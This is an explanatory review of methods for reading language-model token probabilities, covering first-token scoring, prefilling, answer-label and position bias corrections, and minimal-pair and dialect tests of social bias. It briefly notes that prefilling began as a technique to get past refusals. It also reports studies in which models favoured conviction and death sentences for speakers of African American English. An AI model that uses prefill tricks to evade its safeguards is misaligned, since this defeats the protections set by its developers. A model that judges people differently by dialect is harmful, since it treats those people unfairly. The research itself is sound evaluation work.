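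A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found an even larger difference in Gemma 7B, which scored 50.8% on MMLU when graded by its replies and 30.2% when graded by its first tokens. Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading the third token, but this made the results only slightly steadier.

These models date from 2023 or early 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared accuracy from generated answers with accuracy from log probabilities and found differences of 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. The Qwen difference came from a prompt template that didn't fit the position the researchers scored, so it reflects a bad setup rather than a fixed property of Qwen. Even the setups that did fit differed by 2 points, enough to change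 the ranking of models with similar scores.

Researchers who simulate surveys still use first-token scores. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reads the answer letters from the top 20 tokens and records an even split among the options if it finds no usable letter. A model that was about to refuse could then look like a population with evenly divided opinions.

### Why the letter misleads

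*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why first-token scores may not match the model's answer. The reply may start with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that isn't an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

Models often start their replies with something other than an answer letter. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first token was an answer letter only 9.5% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B's was always "The". First-token scoring hides this by ignoring every token except the letters. It still gave Llama an accuracy of 63.1%, so even letters that the model was unlikely to write carried information about its answer. With the same scoring, Gemma's accuracy was 33.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

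When a model's first token is "A", the next token helps show whether it is an answer or an article. An answer usually ends after the letter or continues with a full stop or bracket, while an article can precede almost any word. Cappelletti and colleagues' figures for Microsoft's Phi-4 imply about 84 different continuations after a first-token letter on MMLU.

A model may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher is scoring. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (*Scoring the Wrong Question*, 2026) gave models a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked the models how many of 100 readers would get it right, and scored only the numbers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3 4B usually answered the quoted question first and wrote its forecast on the next line, so at the position the researchers scored, the five numbers had a median combined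 probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a normal-looking forecast, but averaged over three Qwen3 models, it was no better than chance at separating the questions readers got right from those they got wrong.

A tiny combined probability is a warning, but the comparison can still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, an open-source library that prompts a model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and reads the score of the word "True". In the Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million on trivia questions. The score for "True" alone ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised this to 86%. The scores alone don't distinguish this case from the useless forecast, so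 a researcher has to test the method on questions with known answers.

### Prefilling the reply

The usual remedy is to prefill the reply with words such as "The correct option is:" and score the letters at the next position. Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight models and 14 benchmarks. Prefilling raised average accuracy by 1.8 points (Ministral 8B) to 25.9 points (Gemma 2 9B). In Llama 3.1 8B, a letter was the most likely next token on 9.5% of MMLU questions without the prefill and 99.3% with it, and accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Calibration also improved, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.206 to 0.129.

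Prefilling doesn't always help. Phi-4 still put a letter first on only 41% of MMLU questions after prefilling. Gemma 7B's accuracy on a set of moral choices fell from 77.5% to 64.3% with the standard prefill wording, and averaged 70.4% over ten different wordings. An instruction to answer only with one of the options is sometimes nearly as good as prefilling. It raised Gemma 2 9B from 33.9% to 70.2% on MMLU, compared with 72.1% for prefilling, but barely helped Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction is worth trying first because it lets the model begin its own reply.

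Prefilling also changes which tokens can distinguish the options. "New York" and "New Delhi" share a first token, so the researcher has to score the whole names. Guo and colleagues found a less obvious case in a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 5. Adding a space before each number raised the options' combined probability in Qwen3 4B from almost nothing to 99%, but all five options then started with the same space token, so their first-token scores were equal.

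The main drawback of prefilling is that it makes the model continue a reply it might not have started. Without the prefix, the model might have produced a refusal, a clarifying question or step-by-step reasoning. Prefilling began as a way to get past refusals, by making a model continue from text such as "Sure! Here's the answer:". On an opinion question, the letter that follows the prefix therefore shows which option the model ranks highest once it is made to answer. A report of that result should include how often the model refuses without the prefix.

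Prefilling also stops the model from working through a problem before it answers. On arithmetic word problems and ARC-Challenge, Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilled answers sometimes remained noticeably less accurate than free replies. In Guo's forecasting test, prefilling raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 49% to 62%, but the forecasts had a slightly larger squared error than a constant guess of 50%.

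### Choosing a method

For a small or partly trained base model, scoring whole answers without listing the options in the prompt usually gives the clearest signal. Qian and colleagues compared setups by whether scores rose steadily during training, differed clearly from chance and ranked models consistently. In models with 2 billion parameters, scoring whole answers beat other formats in 76% of comparisons, while scoring option letters did so in 20%. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Including five worked examples in the prompt and dividing each answer's score by its length in characters both worked well at both sizes.

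Stronger base models can answer with option letters. Gu and colleagues recommend running both methods and reporting the higher accuracy, which is reasonable for measuring what a model knows. A test for bias has no correct answers, so researchers can't use accuracy to choose between the methods, and choosing the larger effect would exaggerate the bias. They should report both results and treat a preference that appears under only one method as unproven.

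For a chat model, researchers should check the token scores against the written reply, because that is what users see. A researcher can generate 200 replies with the same prompts, label the option each one chooses and count how often it differs from the highest-scoring letter. Four disagreements would mean a mismatch rate of about 2%, and probably no more than 5%. The researcher can then use the scores to measure, with little compute, how narrowly one option beat another. If the mismatch is larger, the researcher can add a formatting instruction or prefill the reply, then repeat the check. Each model family needs its own check, since *Inference for Reasoning Models* shows that a method that works on one can fail on another.

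Comparisons between models should also use the same method for every model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranked answers by log probability for open models but used written replies for closed models, whose scores weren't available. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from either the models or the method. Using written replies for all the models would avoid this problem.

Some chat models reason without being asked. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared the answers models gave when they had to answer immediately with those they gave when the prompt only asked for an answer. Some replies to the second kind of prompt included reasoning, so when a first-token score disagrees with the reply, the model may have solved the problem after the first token. Replies of 16 tokens or fewer almost never contained reasoning.

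When a model always reasons before answering, the researcher has to decide where to read the score. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) explains that reading it right after "Let me think step by step" is a mistake, because the model is about to write reasoning there. Laubrock's empty reasoning block gives only the model's immediate answer. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) reads the scores after the model finishes reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) closes DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, begins an answer for it, and then reads one token. This method also works partway through the reasoning.

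A score read after one chain of thought applies only to that chain. The average over all the chains the model might write is:

P(answer | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Here r is a chain of thought. In practice, the researcher samples several chains and averages the answer's probability after each. If "B" has a probability of 0.99 after seven chains and 0.01 after the other three, the estimate is about 0.70. A single chain would have given an estimate of either 0.99 or 0.01.

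## Finding and removing preferences for answer labels and positions

Label bias, a preference for certain answer letters or positions, can change which of two models scores higher. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
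|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B normally trails GPT-3.5 by 14 percentage points, but it leads by 3 when every correct answer is A.

### Measuring the preference

The test uses the fact that a preference for a letter stays the same when the options move.

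1. Take at least 200 questions. Present each four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once beside every letter.
2. Read the log probability of each letter at the answer position, and check that the letters' combined probability isn't tiny.
3. Average the log probabilities for each letter over all questions and orders.
4. Compare the four averages. Without a preference they are equal, which corresponds to an even split of 25% each. If A's average is 0.7 above B's, the model favours A over B by about 2 to 1 before the content of the options has any effect.

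The four orders of one question aren't independent, so the margin of error should come from the spread between questions.

A preference of 0.7 for A over B changes the choice between them only when the content favours B by less than 0.7. If the content usually favours the correct answer by a wide margin, a model can have a clear preference and still answer almost every question correctly, so it helps to report both the size of the preference and how many answers change when the options are rotated.

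Even without logits, a researcher can look for a preference by counting how often a model chooses each letter in its written answers. Zheng and colleagues sampled 1,000 MMLU questions, 250 for each correct letter. An unbiased model's share of answers at each letter would normally be within about 3 percentage points of 25%. Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often, at 32.3%.

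Their main measure is the standard deviation of recalls, or RStd. A letter's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer is at that letter. The four accuracies in the table have a standard deviation of 9.7 points for Llama 30B and 4.8 points for GPT-3.5.

Rotation doesn't work for "Yes" and "No", because each word has a fixed meaning. The alternative is to use a set of questions with equal numbers of each correct answer, such as "Is 2 plus 4 equal to 6?" and "Is 2 plus 4 equal to 4?" Even then, a difference between the two words' averages doesn't prove a preference for one word, since the model may be better at recognising false statements than true ones.

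### Letter or position

In an ordinary question, A is always first, so the test above measures letter preference and position preference together. To separate them, a researcher can print the letters out of order, for example B, D, A, C, and average the scores by letter and by position.

Suppose there are two options, A and B, and a researcher has swapped their contents often enough for the effect of content to cancel out. A's average logit is 0.9 above B's when A comes first and 0.5 above when B comes first. The preference for the letter A is the mean of these two gaps, 0.7, and the preference for the first position is half their difference, 0.2.

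Zheng and colleagues found that an option's letter affected GPT-3.5's answers on MMLU more than its position did. RStd was 5.5 with the letters in their normal order and 5.1 with the letters shuffled. If position had been the cause, shuffling would have spread the effect over all four letters and brought RStd close to zero. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the option reduced RStd to 1.0.

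That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the letters also changes the task. For the open models, removing them meant replacing first-token scoring with sequence scoring, which usually lowered accuracy. Position preferences also varied between models. Llama 30B still had a clear position preference without letters. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because the label and position preferences had been cancelling each other.

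Changing the prompt helped little. Using numbers instead of letters gave GPT-3.5 an RStd of 3.8, and asking it to reason first gave 4.5. Telling it that the options were in random order and that it should be fair gave 6.1, which is worse than giving no instruction.

### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

The most thorough remedy is to ask every question with the options in several orders and average each option's probability across them. With four options, testing all 24 orders takes 24 times as much compute, and testing only the four rotations takes four times as much. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), rotates the options in only a small sample of questions, estimates the model's bias from them, and uses that estimate to correct its predictions on the rest.

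PriDe treats the observed probability of a letter as proportional to a preference for that letter, called the prior, times a term for the content beside it:

P_observed(letter i) = prior(i) × content(option beside i) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P_observed(letter i) = log prior(i) + log content(option beside i) − log Z

Now average this over the four rotations. Every option appears beside letter i exactly once, so the average of the content term is the same for all four letters, and so is the average of log Z. What remains is log prior(i) plus a constant, and softmax removes the constant:

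prior(i) = softmax(average over rotations of log P_observed(letter i))

This step doesn't need the correct answers. PriDe repeats it for each question in the sample and averages the resulting priors. For each remaining question, it divides the probabilities from the original answer order by the average prior and rescales them to sum to 1. When the sample is 5% of the questions, the test takes 1.15 times as much computation as an uncorrected one.

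Suppose the estimated prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter.

| Letter | Observed | Prior | Observed ÷ prior | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Removing the preference for A puts B ahead. A led B by 0.51 in logits, but the preference had added 0.69 to A's lead, so B leads by 0.18 without it. PriDe usually changes the answer in close calls like this one. Zheng and colleagues found that the model had low confidence in most of the answers PriDe changed, and that the new answer had usually been among the top two already.

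### Does the preference stay the same when the options move?

PriDe assumes that neither the prior nor the content term depends on the order of the options. It also applies one average prior to all the remaining questions, which assumes that the prior varies little between questions. Zheng and colleagues give some support for this last assumption, since samples of 2% to 20% of the questions produced similar priors. They call the assumptions about order reasonable but don't test them directly.

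A model would break these assumptions if it tended to accept the first option that seemed good enough. It would favour the earlier of two plausible options, but have no position preference on a question with only one. Its preference would then depend on where the plausible options are, so no single set of four numbers could describe it.

The rotated sample can also be used to check PriDe's assumption that the prior is constant. Each order of a four-option question gives three independent logit differences, so four rotations give 12. PriDe fits these with six numbers, three for the letters and three for the contents, which leaves six differences to test the fit. If the predicted and observed logits differ by much more than the noise between repeated runs, the prior isn't constant and the correction is unreliable. This check is impossible with two options, because there are only two logit differences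 and PriDe needs two numbers to fit them.

Later results with PriDe are mixed. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU. They measured consistency, the share of the 24 possible answer orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice. PriDe raised accuracy from 54.2% to 59.7% but consistency only from 68.9% to 69.5%. In Qwen3 32B, it lowered consistency from 86.0% to 84.1%.

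PriDe can also worsen results on tasks it wasn't built for. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on questions with several correct answers, selecting every option whose first-token probability passed a threshold. Adding an adapted version of PriDe lowered the share of perfectly answered questions for all seven models, for example from 13.8% to 7.6% for Llama 3 8B. Their most successful method used the same correction but picked options one at a time, so the problem was probably combining the correction with a threshold.

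### Blank questions and balanced samples

An older method, contextual calibration, estimates the preference from a question with no content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for GPT-3. According to *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), the researcher replaces the question with "N/A", "[MASK]" or nothing at all, averages the probabilities that the model gives each answer, and divides the probabilities for real questions by these averages. The method needs only a few extra requests, but a model may respond differently to a blank question than to a real one.

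Bhatt and Ivanova's own method, RBCorr, uses real questions instead. It takes 100 questions in which each label is correct equally often, averages each label's log probability over them, and subtracts that average from the label's score on every other question. They tested it on 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, using yes-no questions, MMLU, and two sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. The table shows the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with two worked examples in each prompt.

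| Test | Uncorrected accuracy | Change with contextual calibration | Change with RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes-no reading questions) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +28.9 |
| Arithmetic (yes-no) | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.4 |
| SNLI (three labels) | 49.0% | +11.7 | +5.4 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7% | −14.0 | −0.3 |

The gain on bAbI means the model could answer most of these questions, but its preference for one word hid this ability. On MMLU, the model had little bias to remove, and contextual calibration added some, probably because the blank question gave a poor estimate of how the model treats the letters A to D in real questions.

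RBCorr uses the correct answers to balance its sample, whereas PriDe balances the content by rotating it. RBCorr therefore works for "Yes" and "No" answers, but not for questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. On four Llama 2 models, RBCorr reduced RStd on MMLU by 35% to 78%, and PriDe reduced it by 41% to 76%. Each method achieved the larger reduction on two of the models.

### Reusing a correction

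Bhatt and Ivanova also tested corrections made for one setting in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction of a correction made for the target setting.

| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 of 912 (22%) | +1.3 points |
| Model, within a family | 105 of 1,008 (10%) | −0.1 points |
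| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10%) | 0.0 points |

Zheng and colleagues were more optimistic, finding that a PriDe prior estimated on one subject area reduced bias in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. However, they kept the model and prompt format fixed and tested transfer only between sets of four-option questions. Bhatt and Ivanova's standard is also strict, and it is hard to meet where the original gain was close to zero, as on MMLU. Both results are compatible with reusing a correction for similar questions in an identical prompt. After any change to the model or the prompt, researchers should estimate the correction again, which takes about 100 questions.

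Adding worked examples to the prompt can change a model's bias towards particular answer labels. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 30B was biased against C when given no examples and towards C when given five.

### Where the preferences come from

Zheng and colleagues found that models within the Llama and Llama 2 families don't consistently prefer the same answer letters. If these preferences arose only because some letters are correct more often in the training data, models trained on the same data should share them, so there are probably other causes.

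Some token preferences exist before training begins. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random token sequences to models whose weights were still random. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token out of roughly 50,000 was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. Changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights, changed which token was predicted most often. In a small Llama-style model the effect was barely stronger than chance.

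This happens because the layers that process each position separately push the residual stream vectors of unrelated texts towards a shared direction. Attention, which at this stage roughly averages over earlier positions, strengthens the effect. The final vectors therefore resemble each other whatever the text, so multiplying them by the unembedding matrix gives the same few tokens higher logits.

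Li and colleagues then trained a model on web text and compared its final-layer vectors with those from before training. The correlation was small but consistently higher than with a model that started from another seed. Li and colleagues didn't test answer letters. Traces of the starting weights that survive training could help explain why related models prefer different letters, but nobody has shown that they do.

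*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Guo and Yuan studied two ordinary models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, which write from left to right, and three diffusion language models, which start from masked positions and fill them in over several steps. Each prompt contained labelled example sentences followed by a new sentence to classify. The labels came from 20 word pairs, including "positive"/"negative" and the arbitrary pair "circle"/"square".

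Many combinations of model and label pair led to label collapse, where the model gives every sentence the same label. With eight examples, four of each label, all five models labeled all 200 sentences "circle". A collapsed model scores 50% on a balanced test, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that guesses at random.

In 33 of 45 cases of collapse, the winning word was the one the model already favoured without any examples. Word frequency in ordinary text predicted the winning word in 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance. The order of the examples also affected which word won. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels, alternating the examples made three models collapse to "ancient", but grouping the same examples by label made all five collapse to "modern".

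### Predicting the written answer from one set of scores

Guo and Yuan also measured how well a single forward pass (one run of the model over the prompt) predicts the labels the model goes on to write. They scored each sentence by the logit difference between the two label words at the answer position. In 88% of 1,502 conditions, the share of sentences these scores labelled "positive" (or the equivalent word) differed from the share in the written answers by less than 10 percentage points.

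A logit difference above 3 in either direction (odds of more than 20 to 1) was a good indicator of collapse. It was right 92.5% of the time and detected 84.7% of the collapses. Logits and outputs agreed more closely here than in the chat models whose first tokens and replies often disagreed, probably because the worked examples showed these models exactly which words to write.

The clearest exception was a diffusion model trained for chat. With "true" and "false" as labels, its first set of scores classified 65% to 94% of sentences correctly, depending on the number of examples, but it wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of all sentences. The first scores usually favored the right answer, and the later steps of writing lost it. Neither ordinary model showed a lasting gap between its scores and its written answers.

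### How strong the bias remains, and training against it

Small open models still show substantial label and position bias. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller and base models. Order also strongly affects answers to opinion questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that GPT-4o-mini and two open models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance.

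The problem matters most when a model acts as a judge, choosing the better of two replies. Judges select training data and rank other models, so a preference for the first reply can bias both. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues measured how often a judge chose the same reply after the two swapped places. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings, Llama 3.1 8B did so only 25.2% of the time when it answered directly. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so this suggests a systematic preference for one position or letter, though unusable verdicts may also have lowered the figure. Qwen3 32B chose the same reply 83.4% of the time.

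The proposed remedy, PA-GRPO, builds on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several replies to a prompt and makes the better ones more likely. PA-GRPO compares replies across different orders of the same options and adds a reward for choosing the same content each time. The table shows how consistent Llama 3.1 8B is on tests including GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and JudgeBench, a harder test of judging.

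| Test | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained, direct answer | Trained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% | 68.2% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 34.8% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 53.9% | 54.1% | 57.2% |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 74.3% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

For its headline result on this model, the paper compares the first and last columns, so it attributes gains to training that reasoning alone would have produced. If the model reasons both before and after training, training adds 20 points on MT-Bench rather than 63. Much of the improvement also comes simply from practising this type of question. Ordinary GRPO, which has no reward for consistency, reached 80.6% on MT-Bench. For Qwen3 32B, it reached 90.6%, compared with 91.6% for PA-GRPO.

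PA-GRPO's reward could make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. It adds 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for agreeing with the most common choice across orders, and subtracts 1 for failing at either. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, a wrong answer that matches the majority therefore scores 0, the same as a right answer that doesn't. On JudgeBench, PA-GRPO made Qwen3 32B slightly more consistent than ordinary GRPO did, but less accurate (59.4% versus 61.4%).

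Neither this study nor Bhatt and Ivanova's includes the strongest models of late 2026, and most of those don't return the scores needed to measure the preference directly. Researchers can still swap the options and compare the written answers.

### When a correction hides the fault

A correction can balance a model's answers without restoring its accuracy, so balance alone doesn't show that the correction worked. Guo and Yuan examined 45 cases of collapse using batch calibration, which subtracts the average logit difference over all the test sentences. It restored a roughly even split in all 45 cases, but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the sentence once the shared preference was removed, so the model went from always giving one label to giving both labels almost at random. Contextual calibration, by comparison, restored balance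 in 16 of the 45 cases.

Batch calibration can also remove real information. If 90% of the messages in a batch are safe, the average score reflects that proportion as well as any preference for the word "safe". Subtracting the average penalises the right answer, most of all for borderline messages.

Training can hide a preference by teaching a model to pass only one version of the test. PA-GRPO always moved letters and positions together, as the standard test does. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues moved both on PreferenceBench, another test of judging, the trained Llama model was 87.2% consistent. Its consistency was only 62.8% when they changed just the letters and 66.9% when they changed just the order. On JudgeBench, the model was 79.0% consistent when only the letters changed and 45.5% when only the order did, so most of the remaining inconsistency there came from position.

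Correcting the scores afterwards doesn't change what the model writes. When Guo and Yuan built contextual calibration into how the diffusion models generate text, it fully repaired only 4 of the 96 conditions they tried, some of which had no collapse to repair, and the models kept choosing "circle". Corrected scores are right for estimating what a model knows, but a report on a deployed system should also give the uncorrected results, because those are the answers its users receive. If the system acts as a judge, its developers can run every comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of comparisons but shows how often the order decided the result.

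## Measuring social and political bias by comparing probabilities

Researchers test for label bias by reordering the answers without changing their content, and for social bias by changing only the person or group a sentence mentions. The two versions of the sentence are called a minimal pair, and the difference between their log probabilities shows which one the model is more likely to generate.

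### Scoring one pair

To test whether a model associates old age with trouble using computers, a researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to "Old people are bad with computers" and "Young people are bad with computers."

| Log probability of | "Old people…" | "Young people…" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group word | −9.0 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| The rest of the sentence | −16.0 | −16.6 | +0.6 |
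| The whole sentence | −25.0 | −24.6 | −0.4 |

The sentence about young people has the higher total only because the model is 2.7 times as likely to start a sentence with "Young" as with "Old", which has nothing to do with computers. Measuring the stereotype requires leaving out the group word and comparing only the words the two sentences share. Those words score 0.6 higher after "Old", so the model is about 1.8 times as likely to finish the sentence this way when it is about old people.

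The corrected difference can still mislead, because an unusual group word can make a model less certain about everything that follows. A second pair with a neutral ending, such as "are waiting for the bus", tests for this. If that ending also scores 0.6 higher after "Old", the first result doesn't show an association with computers. If it scores only 0.1 higher, the remaining 0.5 is a better estimate of the association.

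Most current models process text from left to right, so the group word affects only the probabilities of the words after it. If the group word comes last, the correction leaves nothing to compare. Researchers can avoid this by putting the group word first and scoring one target word later in the sentence. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses a similar measure on a medical version of BERT. It takes sentences about patients' behaviour from hospital notes, changes the description of the patient, and subtracts the target word's log probability when the patient is a white man from its log probability with the changed description.

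Researchers usually report the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, where 50% means no overall preference. In this percentage, a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 3. The average difference measures the size of the preference, but large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Reporting both measures and the spread between pairs avoids most misreadings.

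### Early test sets and their faults

Two collections of sentences made this kind of test popular. For one of them, *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences about nine characteristics, including race, religion, age and disability. Each pair has one sentence about a group that is disadvantaged in the United States and one about an advantaged group. After other workers checked the 2,000 pairs, 1,508 remained.

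Nangia and colleagues tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They hid the shared words one at a time, kept the group words visible, and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words. The more stereotyped sentence got the higher total in 60.5% of pairs for BERT, 64.1% for RoBERTa and 67.0% for ALBERT.

With 1,508 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so all three results are clearly above 50%. The results for single characteristics are much less certain. For example, only 60 pairs concern disability, so the margin there is about 13 points. ALBERT's 81.7% on those pairs is strong evidence of a preference, but BERT's 61.7% could be due to chance.

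Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy's *StereoSet* (2020, formally published 2021) keeps the group the same and changes the description. One example compares "My mother is very overbearing" with "My mother is very accomplished". A third, unrelated ending tests whether the model can recognise a sensible sentence. Nangia and colleagues objected to scoring the words that change, since a model may prefer one adjective only because it is more common.

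Both collections contain many faulty pairs. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined them and two other test sets, and found many examples ambiguous, unclear or nonsensical. Some faults appear in the examples that Nangia and colleagues chose to print. One pair changes "People from the Middle East" to "People from the Canada", so a model could give the first sentence a higher probability because of its grammar. Another, listed under disability, replaces "mentally ill people" with "white people", which compares a disability with a race.

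The *CrowS-Pairs* repository carries a warning that the data may not be a good indicator of social bias, but researchers still use CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) praises the minimal-pair design of CrowS-Pairs while noting that its sentences are short and have no surrounding context. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet as foundational and robust.

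Checks by crowd workers didn't prevent the problem. Anyone using either collection should read a random sample of pairs, remove the faulty ones from the test and see whether the result changes.

### The same content in two dialects

A model can also respond to a group that the text never names. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with African American English (AAE) and Standardized American English (SAE). They adapted a sociolinguistics experiment in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

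They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and read the probability of adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. The association between an adjective x and AAE is the average log ratio over all n pairs:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ_i [log P(x | AAE text i) − log P(x | SAE text i)]

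A positive value means the adjective is more likely after AAE. Because the same adjective appears in both terms, its general frequency largely cancels out. Scoring the adjective rather than the tweets also avoids a problem with token counts. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that six tokenizers used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for AAE than for standard English. The extra tokens would tend to lower the summed log probability of an AAE tweet, regardless of what the model associated with its author.

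Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 (another older Google model), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took the adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933 and asked Americans which traits they associated with different ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the five that people chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' top adjectives were less favourable overall than those in any of the human studies.

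The results were very different when the prompt named a person's race. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top adjectives for Black people were all positive, while those for AAE speakers were all negative. Both sets of results come from probabilities, so the contrast is between naming race and implying it through dialect, not between probabilities and written answers.

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests why. Developers used human feedback (people's ratings of a model's replies) to train GPT-3.5 but not GPT-3. In the table, favourability runs from −2 to 2. Stereotype strength is the average association for the adjectives people chose in 1933 minus the average for the other adjectives.

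| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Only the two changes for named race were statistically significant. Human feedback seems to have changed the model's statements about Black people but not its responses to AAE. Larger models also associated AAE with stereotypes more strongly than smaller ones did, although they were better at predicting AAE text.

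A strength of 0.19 means that AAE raises the probability of a stereotyped adjective by about 21% relative to other adjectives. This shift is small for any single prediction but consistent across thousands of texts.

Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with occupations. Psychologist, professor and economist had some of the weakest associations with AAE, while cook, soldier, guard and several entertainment jobs had some of the strongest. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, although the association explained only 19% of the variation in prestige.

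In a third experiment, the models chose whether to convict imaginary defendants based only on a tweet attributed to each defendant. They convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of SAE speakers. In prompts where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers. The difference in convictions appeared in every model, and the difference in death sentences appeared in every model except T5.

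To get these verdicts, the researchers corrected the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted" for the model's preference between the two words without a tweet, then counted the higher one as the decision. They didn't have the models write verdicts, partly because some would have needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals. The percentages therefore measure how dialect shifts a forced choice, and the models might have written different verdicts. A chatbot that refuses to sentence anyone could still show the same shift.

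The evidence that the models respond to AAE in particular is stronger. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors showed that a general bias against dialects or non-standard text could not account for the results. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for the near future, were enough to produce the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

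### What newer models show

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, repeated the test on Llama 3 8B and found that it associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. This differs from the earlier pattern, and Mistral 7B's pattern differed from both. The older models' stereotypes therefore don't carry over unchanged to every newer model.

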